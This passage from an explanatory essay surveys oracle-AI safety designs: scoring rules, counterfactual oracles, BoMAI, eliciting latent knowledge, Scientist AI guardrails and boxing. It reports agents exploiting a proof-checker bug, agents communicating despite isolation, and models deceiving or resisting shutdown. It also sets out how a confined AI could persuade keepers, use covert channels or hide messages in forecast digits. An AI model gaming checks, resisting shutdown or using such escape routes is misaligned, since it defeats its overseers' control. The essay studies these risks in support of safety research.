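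Competition between predictors may work best for an arbitrary controller. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. If the controller picks an easier option, every predictor's accuracy improves by the same amount, so no predictor's score changes. Suppose two predictors both say 0.2 for the mill, when the true figure is 0.5. If one switches to 0.5, the controller, which acts on the most favourable forecast, buys the mill. The honest predictor then expects a penalty of 0.25 and its rival expects 0.34. Switching therefore gains the honest predictor 0.09, which makes the shared lie unstable.

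The paper also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the right incentives. These rules don't depend on G, so the same pair of predictors could advise any controller. Predictors that maximize only their own scores have nothing to gain from agreeing on a lie, because the total of their scores is fixed.

In small experiments, neural networks predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated client chose an action based on the predictions. When training rewarded influence and nothing counteracted it, the networks became more accurate about the actions the client took but much less accurate overall, and the client's results levelled off. Networks trained to compete kept improving on both measures. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. The theory assumes that all the predictors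 have the same information, which would be roughly true of copies of one oracle.

### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two other designs, one of which is the counterfactual oracle, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They assume the oracle is willing to manipulate people, and try to remove anything it could gain by doing so.

1. Someone asks a question that an automatic system will later be able to check, such as the price of steel in six months.
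2. The oracle writes its answer, and the machine holds it back.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, perhaps with a probability of 1 in 100.
4. If the device erases it, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits six months, compares the answer with the actual price, and scores the oracle.
5. If the device doesn't erase it, people read it and use it, and the oracle gets a fixed score whatever happens.

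The oracle can improve its expected score only through the cases where its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it writes whatever would be most accurate if nobody read it. Lowering the chance of erasure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 doesn't change which answer is best, although a system that learns from its scores would need many erasures to learn anything.

Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.25 if the newspaper publishes nothing. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.25. When people read this, the chance rises to 0.30, so the answer becomes slightly wrong, but the oracle had no incentive to make the bank fail. It could still do so by accident. If the chance without publication were 0.55, the oracle would answer 0.55, and publishing that answer would raise the chance to 0.98.

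This design suits questions about events that will happen regardless of the answer and leave a record, such as prices, weather or the results of a planned experiment. It can't handle a question like "What could you tell me that would help most?", because advice has to be read to help anyone.

The mill question falls in between. To score a forecast about buying the mill, the controller must sometimes buy the mill after the answer has been erased. It could carry out a randomly chosen option whenever an answer is erased. With 1,000 options and a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, it would score the forecast for any particular option once in 100,000 questions. That is enough incentive for an oracle that calculates expected scores exactly. The controller would waste some money on bad purchases, but nothing in the design depends on what the controller wants. It could even ask what a team of metallurgists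 would recommend after a year's study, provided that it paid for the study whenever the answer was erased.

The guarantee is weaker if many such oracles are running. When one oracle's answer is erased and scored, people have still read the other oracles' answers. The oracles might then score well by all nudging events in a predictable direction. Erasing all the answers together would remove this incentive, but it would also leave everyone without advice at the same time.

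Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a list the controller writes. The oracle picks one item, and the controller acts on it and scores the oracle on the result. A choice from 1,000 items carries about 10 bits of information, which is too little to contain a persuasive essay or a hidden computer program.

This suits questions such as which of twenty alloys will prove strongest, where the answer is useful because someone acts on it. It can't provide an idea that isn't on the list, so the controller again has to think of the plans. A long series of yes-or-no questions could spell out a new plan one digit at a time, but each extra answer gives the oracle another chance to steer.

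A small amount of information can do harm. Suppose the list for the bank has two items, "it will fail" and "it will survive", and the oracle scores a point for being right. The first answer would come true 98% of the time if the oracle gave it, and the second 70% of the time, so the oracle says that the bank will fail. The controller must therefore be willing to accept the consequences of every item on the list, including items the oracle chooses for a bad reason.

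Instead of scoring the oracle for accuracy, the controller could score it by how many paperclips the chosen plan produced. The oracle's goal during the task would then be to produce paperclips, and the same method could make it serve any goal the controller can measure. But this gives up the idea of an oracle whose only goal is to be right.

### A sealed room

All these designs assume that the oracle can't get a high score in some other way, such as by seizing the machine that keeps the scores. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), an agent for which seizing power would be pointless.

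BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes only its rewards in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends, and any remaining steps give zero reward. By the time the operator can do anything outside, the episode's rewards are already fixed, so a plan to take over the world would not increase them.

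The agent learns by weighing all the computable models of its world and acting on the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the text instead, and this happens more often when the agent expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor takes over less and less often, and that

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\left(V_i^{\text{agent}} - V_i^{\text{mentor}}\right) \ge 0$$

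with probability 1, where $V_i$ is the expected reward in episode $i$. In the long run, then, the agent does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do vastly better, because it would learn far more than any human from the same observations, but they don't prove this.

The safety result needs more care because the computer stores the rewards in memory that someone could later change. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever the memory eventually contains, and try to trick the operator into having someone tamper with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with it, this belief fits the evidence as well as the correct one.

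The designers favour the correct belief by assigning lower initial probabilities to models that use more memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial probability by a number $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, ten extra units make a model ten billion times less probable. A model that tracks how the agent's words affect the outside world, and how those effects change its reward, should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. According to the theorem, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually settle for good on models in which its rewards don't depend on its effects outside the room.

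One main assumption is that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's true behaviour. This requires an enormous range of models, some simulating the entire world, so nobody could run the algorithm. The other main assumption is that any highly accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one.

There is little evidence for the memory assumption. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) compared neural networks that had performed well on ten simulated control tasks. Tasks described by more variables tended to need wider networks, from 8 units in the widest layer for a pendulum to 1,600 for a two-legged walker on rough ground. But these were separate tasks written by different programmers, and the assumption is about a single room with and without its surroundings.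 Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

The theorem also describes only what happens eventually. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it.

If all this worked, BoMAI would answer questions even for an operator who wanted to maximise paperclips. It would have no preference about what happened outside the room, so it wouldn't withhold a good design for turning a city into wire. But the operator has to give the reward before leaving the room, and can't wait to see how many paperclips the design produces. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can tell a correct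 answer from one that is merely convincing.

Their 2021 version describes two ways to narrow this gap. In one, two agents in the sealed room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator ends the episode by reading a description of a future event and typing in a probability. The agent aims for that number to get a good logarithmic score once the outcome is known. This applies a proper scoring rule to the operator, so the agent does well by leaving the operator with accurate beliefs. To stop the agent from trying to rig the outcome, the designers build it to predict outcomes as if its actions had no effect on them.

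This variant could help a controller decide about the mill, since "the mill will make 20 million paperclips" will turn out to be true or false. It still needs a later record of how many paperclips the mill made, which might be wrong.

### Being right and being judged right

Suppose the controller learns how many paperclips it has from a counter in a warehouse. It asks the oracle what the counter will read under each of a million plans, and the oracle predicts every reading perfectly. The counter works under most plans, and the best of these yields 20 million paperclips. But the counter jams under ten plans and shows a trillion. The controller picks one of those ten because it is searching for the highest reading, even though the oracle had no wish to deceive it.

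*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the same problem with an example involving cameras. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted scenes people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model must in some sense know about the tampering to predict the picture, and the problem is getting it to report what it knows.

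If a model is trained to answer questions like "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" using cases in which people know the answer, at least two ways of answering would fit the training cases. The model could report what it knows, or it could work out what a person looking at the evidence would believe and report that. The two methods give different answers only when the person would be wrong, which is when people most need the model to report what it knows.

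Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why better training data don't guarantee a truthful model. If some of the trainers' answers are mistaken, a model scores better by telling people what they believe than by telling the truth. If none are mistaken, both strategies score equally well, so the scores don't determine which one the model learns. A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because it compares the model's answer with the answer the scorer recorded, which may be wrong.

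Part of the difficulty is translation. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of a problem it published, describes the core of that problem as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The controller faces the same problem whenever it needs a forecast in terms it can score.

A partial solution might be enough for many purposes. According to the abstract of a talk by Christiano, which Gerlach posted for an event as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, extracting such knowledge in only the most straightforward cases would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely. In these cases, people can be fairly sure what the model knows and can put it into ordinary words. A jammed counter is probably such a case, since the oracle's prediction depends on a fact that the controller would understand at once.

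The problem still appears to be open in 2026. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that there is no surefire way to understand what trained models believe, and that the most common method is some variation on asking them. Researchers have also had difficulties with the Alignment Research Center's own programme. GreaterWrong's index *eliciting latent knowledge* lists a May 2025 post by David Matolcsi about one of them, estimating very small probabilities.

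This limits which arbitrary goals the combined system can pursue effectively. An accurate oracle could make the controller superhuman at producing high readings on a particular counter, or at any other goal that consists of a recorded measurement. Such a goal would count against the view that superintelligences can have only moral goals. Producing actual paperclips is harder, because the controller must either inspect the warehouse well enough to catch every kind of false reading or get the oracle to reveal what it knows about them. Making people flourish would be harder still, because no instrument measures flourishing directly and people can misjudge it even when they have the evidence.

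## Whether hard questions can be answered without goals

An oracle that tries to get a good score can sometimes improve it by influencing events or by deceiving whoever keeps the records. A system without goals would have no reason to do either. Such systems can already answer easy questions, as a pocket calculator does with sums. It is much less clear that one could design a new alloy or work out whether a steel mill will still be profitable in ten years.

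### Finding an answer takes a search

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that a system could answer hard questions without having goals. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. One of his complaints, set out in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps plans routes far better than a person can, but it does not try to maximise any utility. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. A reply from the institute's side admitted that the institute had not yet addressed this point in clear argumentative writing.

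Yudkowsky had already argued the opposite in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). In his view, a system that answers hard questions needs the goal of answering them, and that goal leads to others, such as choosing efficient strategies, improving its own code and acquiring information. He didn't mind if people preferred another word to "goal". He cared about "optimization pressure", the power to hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. An answerer that finds the one working setting of the mill's 40 switches has hit a target of one in a trillion, whatever people call the process.

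Yudkowsky also argued against Karnofsky that route planning is an unusually easy case, because the program starts with a complete map and programmers already know good methods for searching it. Rubik's Cube is harder. People took about thirty years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position, and they had to invent new mathematics and programs to do it. A system that could settle such a question from scratch would have to do original research, which includes deciding what to try next.

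LessWrong's encyclopedia entry gives a short version of the argument. An oracle could believe many things, few of which are correct, so something must select the correct ones. That selection is an optimization process with a goal, and the oracle might achieve the goal better by killing everything on earth.

A search does seem to need some way to tell better candidates from worse ones, but it doesn't follow that it needs a goal for the world, because the candidates can be routes or proofs instead of future states of the world. A participant in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested that Google Maps does have a goal, but that its only goal is to make the pixels on the screen show the shortest route. Even that may attribute too much to the program, which compares routes by length and never compares a world where the screen works with one where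 someone has smashed it. A program that did make that comparison might try to protect the screen.

Choosing a strategy, one of the activities on Yudkowsky's list, can happen entirely inside the computer. A chess program decides which moves to examine first without considering its effects on the world around it. Acquiring information, also on the list, can require acting on the world. Someone has to heat an alloy to find out whether it cracks at 900 degrees, and a system that chooses and runs such experiments is choosing among effects on the world. An answerer can avoid this by stating how uncertain it is and, if asked, saying which experiment would reduce the uncertainty most. The controller then decides whether to run it. This is slower, and the answerer will know less than a system that runs its own experiments.

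The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tools will tend to become agents for two reasons. A system that can choose its own data and computations should learn faster than one that can't, and businesses will prefer systems that don't have to wait for a person. *From AGI to ASI* also says that the cost and slowness of human feedback will push developers towards autonomy. The commercial reason concerns what people will build, while Armstrong's argument requires only that they could build an answerer. The point about learning is more serious, because it suggests that an answerer without goals might never become superintelligent.

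*From AGI to ASI* describes a related worry, the "abstraction barrier", which is Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that systems trained mostly on human writing may not get beyond human concepts. For example, a model trained only on writing from before Newton would be very unlikely to reach general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If new concepts have to come from raw measurements and repeated testing, a system that only answers questions would depend on people to do the testing.

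AI systems answered some extremely hard questions in 2026. In October, for example, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But developers train models of this kind partly by rewarding success, so the result doesn't show that an answerer trained without rewards could do the same. Rewarding success can also encourage cheating. *From AGI to ASI* reports a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one and get approval without proving the original conjecture. The trick spread quickly through the group, though several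 other agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

### Whether beliefs come apart from values

A system without goals would answer from its beliefs alone. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the institute that Karnofsky criticised, doubts that beliefs and goals can be separated so neatly. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor rejects both the view that goals converge as intelligence increases and Arbital's strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that pursuing an unusual goal brings no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Taylor argues instead that minds have "oblique" components, which change as the mind becomes more intelligent but don't all converge.

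Taylor argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce identical behaviour. Suppose one paperclip maker thinks a strike at the mill is 50% likely and values all paperclips equally. Another thinks the chance is two thirds, but values paperclips made during a strike half as much. If an option yields $x$ paperclips with a strike and $y$ without one, the first maker scores it at $\tfrac{1}{2}x+\tfrac{1}{2}y$ and the second at $\tfrac{1}{3}x+\tfrac{1}{3}y$. They rank all options the same way, so nobody could tell them apart by watching what they buy.

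This is a problem for anyone trying to infer an agent's goals from its actions, but an answerer reports its beliefs directly. If the two makers answered honestly, one would say 50% and the other 67%, and we could check whose figures were more accurate against the records of many strikes.

But records can't settle everything. Taylor's other example is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a market in which programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere. The market keeps adjusting these probabilities to fit its other estimates, so they don't stay fixed the way a goal is supposed to.

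Two answerers could therefore agree on everything testable and still disagree on other questions, and a controller that relied on one of them would pick up its leanings. This casts doubt on whether an answerer could be perfectly neutral, but it doesn't show that the answerer would have a goal. By Armstrong's informal test, something with a goal reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and a stubborn opinion about an unprovable theorem doesn't produce that pattern. Taylor also accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, so the thesis threatens Armstrong's conclusion much less than convergence would.

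In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence can't be separated from values, by which he means any systematic preferences, including preferences about what deserves attention. Any realistic situation allows far too many possibilities for a computer to examine, so a mind with no sense of what matters would never finish thinking. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. But Heylighen also holds that language models have no goals of their own. In his view, they absorb a sense of relevance from human writing and take their goal from the user's request.

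So an objection to the orthogonality thesis supports the possibility of a system that answers questions without having goals. But a system might learn more from human writing than a sense of relevance. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which language models deceived people or resisted being shut down. These results are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that such models have no motive to preserve themselves.

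### Agents that arise inside a predictor

Goals could also appear in a system without anyone putting them there. Natural selection favoured only successful copying, yet it produced people who care about music and justice. Yudkowsky used this example in 2008 to warn about powerful optimization of any kind.

Training a predictor might involve trying out a vast number of programs and keeping the ones that predict best. One of them could contain a reasoner that has a goal and works out that accurate predictions will keep it in use. It would then predict accurately, so its training record would be as good as that of a program with no goals, and it could later distort an important answer. *The Obliqueness Thesis* calls such reasoners "optimization daemons". In one of Taylor's examples, a betting program in the logical induction market manipulates the probabilities to bring itself into existence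 in the real world.

A system can predict an agent without containing one. A system that forecasts burglaries has to represent what burglars want, but it doesn't have the goal of stealing. The worry is that an agent the system represents, or one that arises in it by accident, might gain influence over its answers.

Taylor thinks any simple division of a system into beliefs and values will break down in this way once the system has enough computing power. A commenter replied that designers could build something like an immune system against daemons. Taylor agreed that a theory of agents which daemons could not undermine would count against the thesis. Most of these examples involve idealised systems that nobody could run, so they show that the problem is conceivable but give little evidence of how often it would happen in practice.

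This objection would be a good reason to distrust the answerer itself, but it does very little to support convergence. If superintelligent predictors tend to produce inner agents with accidental goals, then superintelligences can have accidental goals. For convergence to hold, all the inner agents would also have to turn out moral.

### Records of who said what

Bengio and colleagues think that current systems acquire unintended goals in two main ways. Language models learn to imitate people, who have drives, and developers then reward the models' outputs for their effects on the people who judge them. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, Scientist AI, is meant to avoid both.

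Software would convert every source into labelled records before training begins, to deal with imitation. A direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved theorem would be recorded as a statement of fact. Almost everything else would become a record of what a particular source said and when. One example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record that the society said this in 2025 is true, although the claim is false.

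The predictor then has to explain the record, and whenever someone asserts a claim, it must consider the claim's truth as one possible reason for the assertion. It would therefore treat a person's plea not to be switched off as evidence about that person, and would have no reason to produce such pleas itself. Users could ask whether the warehouse counter has jammed, rather than whether a person would say it had. Bengio and colleagues expect the factual question to keep its intended meaning because one real jam would explain many separate records. They treat this as an assumption for others to test, and accept that it only partly solves the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned.

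Moral claims are handled the same way. "Torture is wrong" enters the data as something people have said, and the authors do not promise that the predictor will converge on moral truth, even if there is such a thing. The predictor might assign a probability near one to the claim that turning people into wire is wrong and still forecast how much wire they would make. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge always motivates would have to explain where the motive comes from in such a system.

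The training target is a probability that depends only on fixed inputs:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate of the probability that $y$ is true given $x$, $P_0$ is a broad set of initial probabilities, and $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records. The right-hand side is what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing the records. That belief can be mistaken if the records are poor, so "honest" means that the answer doesn't depend on what anyone will do with it. The initial probabilities matter most where the records provide little evidence, which is where Taylor's doubts about neutrality apply. Bengio and colleagues list a neutral starting point among their assumptions.

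For hard questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements. If the question is whether an alloy will crack, the Explainer might suggest that the alloy contains too much sulphur. The predictor estimates how likely that is, and how likely the alloy is to crack with and without too much sulphur. It averages over many such suggestions. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch.

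Yudkowsky's argument applies directly to the Explainer, because the Explainer chooses what to think about. It does exert optimization pressure, but training scores its suggestions by how well they help explain the fixed records. Likewise, if a component learns to search databases or run code, its success must be measured by how much it reduces error on the training objective. Bengio and colleagues place actions such as gathering new information in separate code outside the predictor, or leave them to people.

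No one has tested whether this would be enough for superhuman answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that the labelled records keep everything that ordinary language models learn from, and that one could in principle recover a language model's next-word predictions from the predictor. But a model that has only learned to predict text is easier to match than one that developers have also trained by reward to solve problems.

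### Training that ignores consequences

To avoid rewarding the predictor for its effects on people, developers must not let anything in training depend on what its answers do to the world. The rule covers selection as well as explicit rewards. Developers may not choose between two trained versions by comparing their errors after release, because the version with smaller errors might have made events more predictable. A company would also break the rule if it dropped a version because customers disliked its forecasts. The results of past answers can be included in a larger set of records for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

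Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical version of this condition and illustrate it with a random walk. The walk could be the price of steel, moving up or down by one dollar a day, with the chance of a rise equal to whatever chance the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range would be correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. A predictor with the goal of raising the price by ten dollars could announce 75% whenever the price was below its target and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would still be accurate.

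Apart from the forecasts, nothing in this world distinguishes up from down. The condition says that a predictor must treat such interchangeable futures alike. If $z$ is the distance of the price from its starting point, and $b(z)$ is the amount by which the announced chance of a rise exceeds one half, then

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

The scheming predictor violates this condition. It announces 75% both at five dollars above the start and at five dollars below, so $b$ is 0.25 in both places. But the condition allows a predictor to keep pulling the price back to where it started, because that target is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap but don't analyse how many such symmetries the real world contains. They also impose the condition on the training process, not on the predictor itself. The predictor would almost certainly fail it before training and could still fail it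 afterwards by making lopsided errors.

Sometimes each of several forecasts would be accurate if it were published. The bank, for example, fails 30% or 98% of the time depending on which figure the newspaper prints. In this design, the scaffold, which is the code around the predictor, selects the forecast to release. It could follow a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with less estimated harm. People can inspect such a rule much more easily than a preference hidden in a neural network.

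The scaffold also supplies whatever agency the system needs. *AI Safety* (2026), which fits the predictor into a wider set of safety measures, gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. Before anything is installed, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and checks that don't rely on the predictor back up its estimate.

For the predictor's own answers, the guardrail compares the chance of a specified harm $H$ if the system releases the answer with the chance if it stays silent. It withholds the answer when

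$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid \text{silence}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds of harm would rise by about 2.3. With $\alpha$ set at 0.1, the system would withhold that answer. But if a hundred answers each stayed just under the limit and their effects on the log-odds added up, the chance of harm would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the whole series of released answers would be acceptably safe even if the predictor were perfect.

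### The odds of a dangerous predictor

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated the right harms could get past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than an agreed amount, compared with never answering. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

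$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To define these numbers, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their error on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is therefore at most $C \times R$, and so is the overall share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

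The only difficulty is showing that the two numbers are small. The argument about $C$ is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only if they happened to correlate with features that training does respond to.

For $R$, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 separate messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

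Bengio and colleagues say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because of the independence assumption. One network makes all 10,000 judgements, so a single misconception, such as the belief that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause every error at once. If one predictor in a hundred had that misconception, the dangerous share would be about 1%.

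A more careful version of the argument uses geometry. Suppose a predictor can err in a million independent ways and is dangerous only if at least 1% of its total squared error falls on a particular hundred of them. If the predictors in a band are spread evenly over all directions of error, the average share falling on that hundred is 0.01%, and by the paper's formula the chance of reaching 1% is below one in $10^{7800}$. Real networks don't spread their errors evenly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result weakens if the dangerous errors lie along directions in which a network can vary a lot with little effect on its training error.

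Another reason for caution about $R$ is that a network with random settings almost never predicts well, so the bands with small errors contain only the rare networks that do. The intuition that random settings wouldn't add up to a scheme is much weaker for networks that already predict better than any human, since they must contain a great deal of organised reasoning. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need the claim to hold within each band, and they defend it by pointing to how coordinated the errors would have to be, but an inner agent could coordinate them.

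They reply that an inner agent would have to either reveal itself in the Explainer's written reasoning or produce a coherent pattern of wrong answers, which training penalises. They concede that some internal processes might never be put into words. The penalty is also small if there are few wrong answers. The argument is meant for harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it is less reassuring about an answerer that is accurate for years and then misleads the controller once.

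Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. A simpler result doesn't depend on the claim about $C$. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal reasoner, so it becomes safe if the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the same guardrail. However, this result doesn't specify how much computing power is enough.

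### The predictor and the system around it

The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, hazards of which the records contain no evidence, or interactions between several predictors. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the records or the initial probabilities. The software that labels the records exists only as a list of requirements. These limitations all affect whether the answers would be good, so they matter as much to a paperclip controller as to a hospital.

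They also exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They note that a scaffold may consult both the predictor and an untrusted agent, and the resulting system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. This is a large omission for anyone hoping to make AI safe, but it doesn't undermine Armstrong's argument, which requires a system that answers questions and leaves the goal to someone else.

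*From AGI to ASI* accepts that capability and agency can in theory be separated, but still classes an oracle in a persistent world as an agent that acts through text. This fairly describes the oracle's effect on the world, since people act on its answers, but it leaves open how the oracle arrives at them. A barometer in a harbour also affects which ships sail, without choosing its readings for that purpose.

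According to the same passage, an oracle whose only goal was to minimise its future errors would, like the bank oracle, have reason to influence events. This objection concerns the answerer itself, but only if it has that goal. Bengio and colleagues train their predictor to fit existing records, which future events cannot change. The objection would apply if developers began updating the predictor on its live results, which commercial pressure makes quite likely.

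If the design works, even its guardrail could serve a paperclip maximiser. The designers choose which event counts as the harm $H$, and the predictor estimates its probability. Bengio and colleagues have in mind harms such as a system escaping human oversight. But a controller that built its own scaffold could define $H$ as ending the year with fewer than 20 million paperclips, and the same code would then block any action that made this more likely.

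## Keeping an unwilling system confined

A predictor without aims would have no reason to escape its operator. If nobody can build one that is intelligent enough, the paperclip controller will have to get its answers from a system that has aims and may not want to be confined. In this case the oracle is benevolent and the controller is dangerous, whereas most work on confinement assumes a dangerous captive and reasonable keepers. The practical problem in both cases is how a keeper of roughly human ability can confine a far more intelligent system and still learn from it.

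### Programs that leak

Computer scientists first met a version of this problem with ordinary software. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program might do its job badly, or it might secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Bad work shows in the results, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He was concerned with secrecy, while an oracle's keeper worries mostly about influence, but both need to know every way a program can affect things outside it.

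The program could leak data in many ways. It could write the data to a file that its owner can read, or encode a few bits of it in the bill. It could also vary how hard it works the computer, so that another program running at the same time can detect the change in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication. A suitable code can get a message through however small the effect on the computer's speed, though perhaps very slowly.

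A program that keeps no memory between runs and never calls on any other program can't leak, but Lampson considered requiring this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. A milder rule lets the customer fix in advance whatever goes into the remaining channels, for example by calculating the bill from published prices. Applying this rule to covert channels may mean deliberately slowing the program down, which is inefficient, so a more efficient option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that operators could close the other channels with little loss of performance, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

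Isolation can fail in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated.

An oracle's answer is also a channel, and its keeper can't control it in Lampson's way, because a keeper who could fix the answer in advance would have no need to ask. The keeper can only limit how much information the answer contains.

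### The leakproof world

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a much stricter form of isolation, which he called the "leakproof singularity". People would create AI inside a simulated world and watch it there, and nothing could get out. Chalmers concluded that this is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful to people only if it affects them, and at a minimum they have to observe it. Once they do, information has left the simulation.

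People also control the exit, so an AI that could talk to them might persuade them to open it, perhaps by describing the diseases it would cure. An AI that had only read human writing could learn enough psychology to behave in whatever way would make its observers let it out. A leakproof simulated world therefore has to keep out information about humans too, and even then its design might contain clues about its designers. Chalmers thought an AI far beyond human intelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, but that a simulated world might hold earlier systems long enough for people to study them.

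Keeping information from the oracle would seriously handicap the paperclip controller. The oracle can already learn from the controller's question about the steel mill that steel exists and that someone wants to buy a mill. It would also need to know a lot about the workers to forecast a strike. An oracle that knew nothing about people could still prove theorems, but it couldn't give much business advice.

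### Limits that keepers can combine

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper examined less extreme limits, which keepers could use together. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a possible physical box. Designers could put the oracle in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and bury the cage in a concrete bunker with explosives that a person could set off. The oracle would have no limbs and little or no control over moving parts. Simple barriers are best, because an oracle might hack an advanced lock with a blinking light but couldn't break through a wall.

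These measures are meant to stop the oracle from acting directly, but they don't control what it says. It might talk someone into releasing it, design a useful machine with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. The paper concludes that confining a superintelligence does not by itself make it safe.

Short answers are meant to slow persuasion. If the oracle can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, so a hidden message of 100 characters (800 bits) would take at least 505 answers. Longer answers are more useful but give the oracle more room to hide a message. If it gave probabilities to three digits and used only the last digit for its message, it would need about 240 forecasts, all of them accurate enough for most decisions. Someone outside would have to know how to read the message. The paper acknowledges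 that even without a hidden message, the oracle can steer events through its choice of answers.

Keepers could also reset the oracle after each answer, much as Lampson required programs to keep no memory between runs. This prevents some long-term plans. But *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out, in discussing attempts to restrict the oracle's information, that a superintelligence can infer a huge amount from any question, and that people would need an intelligence like the oracle's to judge well how much a question reveals. A fresh copy might therefore quickly work out much of what the previous one knew.

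Running the oracle on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer would add a further layer of confinement, because breaking out of one would only lead to the next. This is useful mainly for an oracle that answers technical questions. The 2012 paper warns against naively relying on a simulated world.

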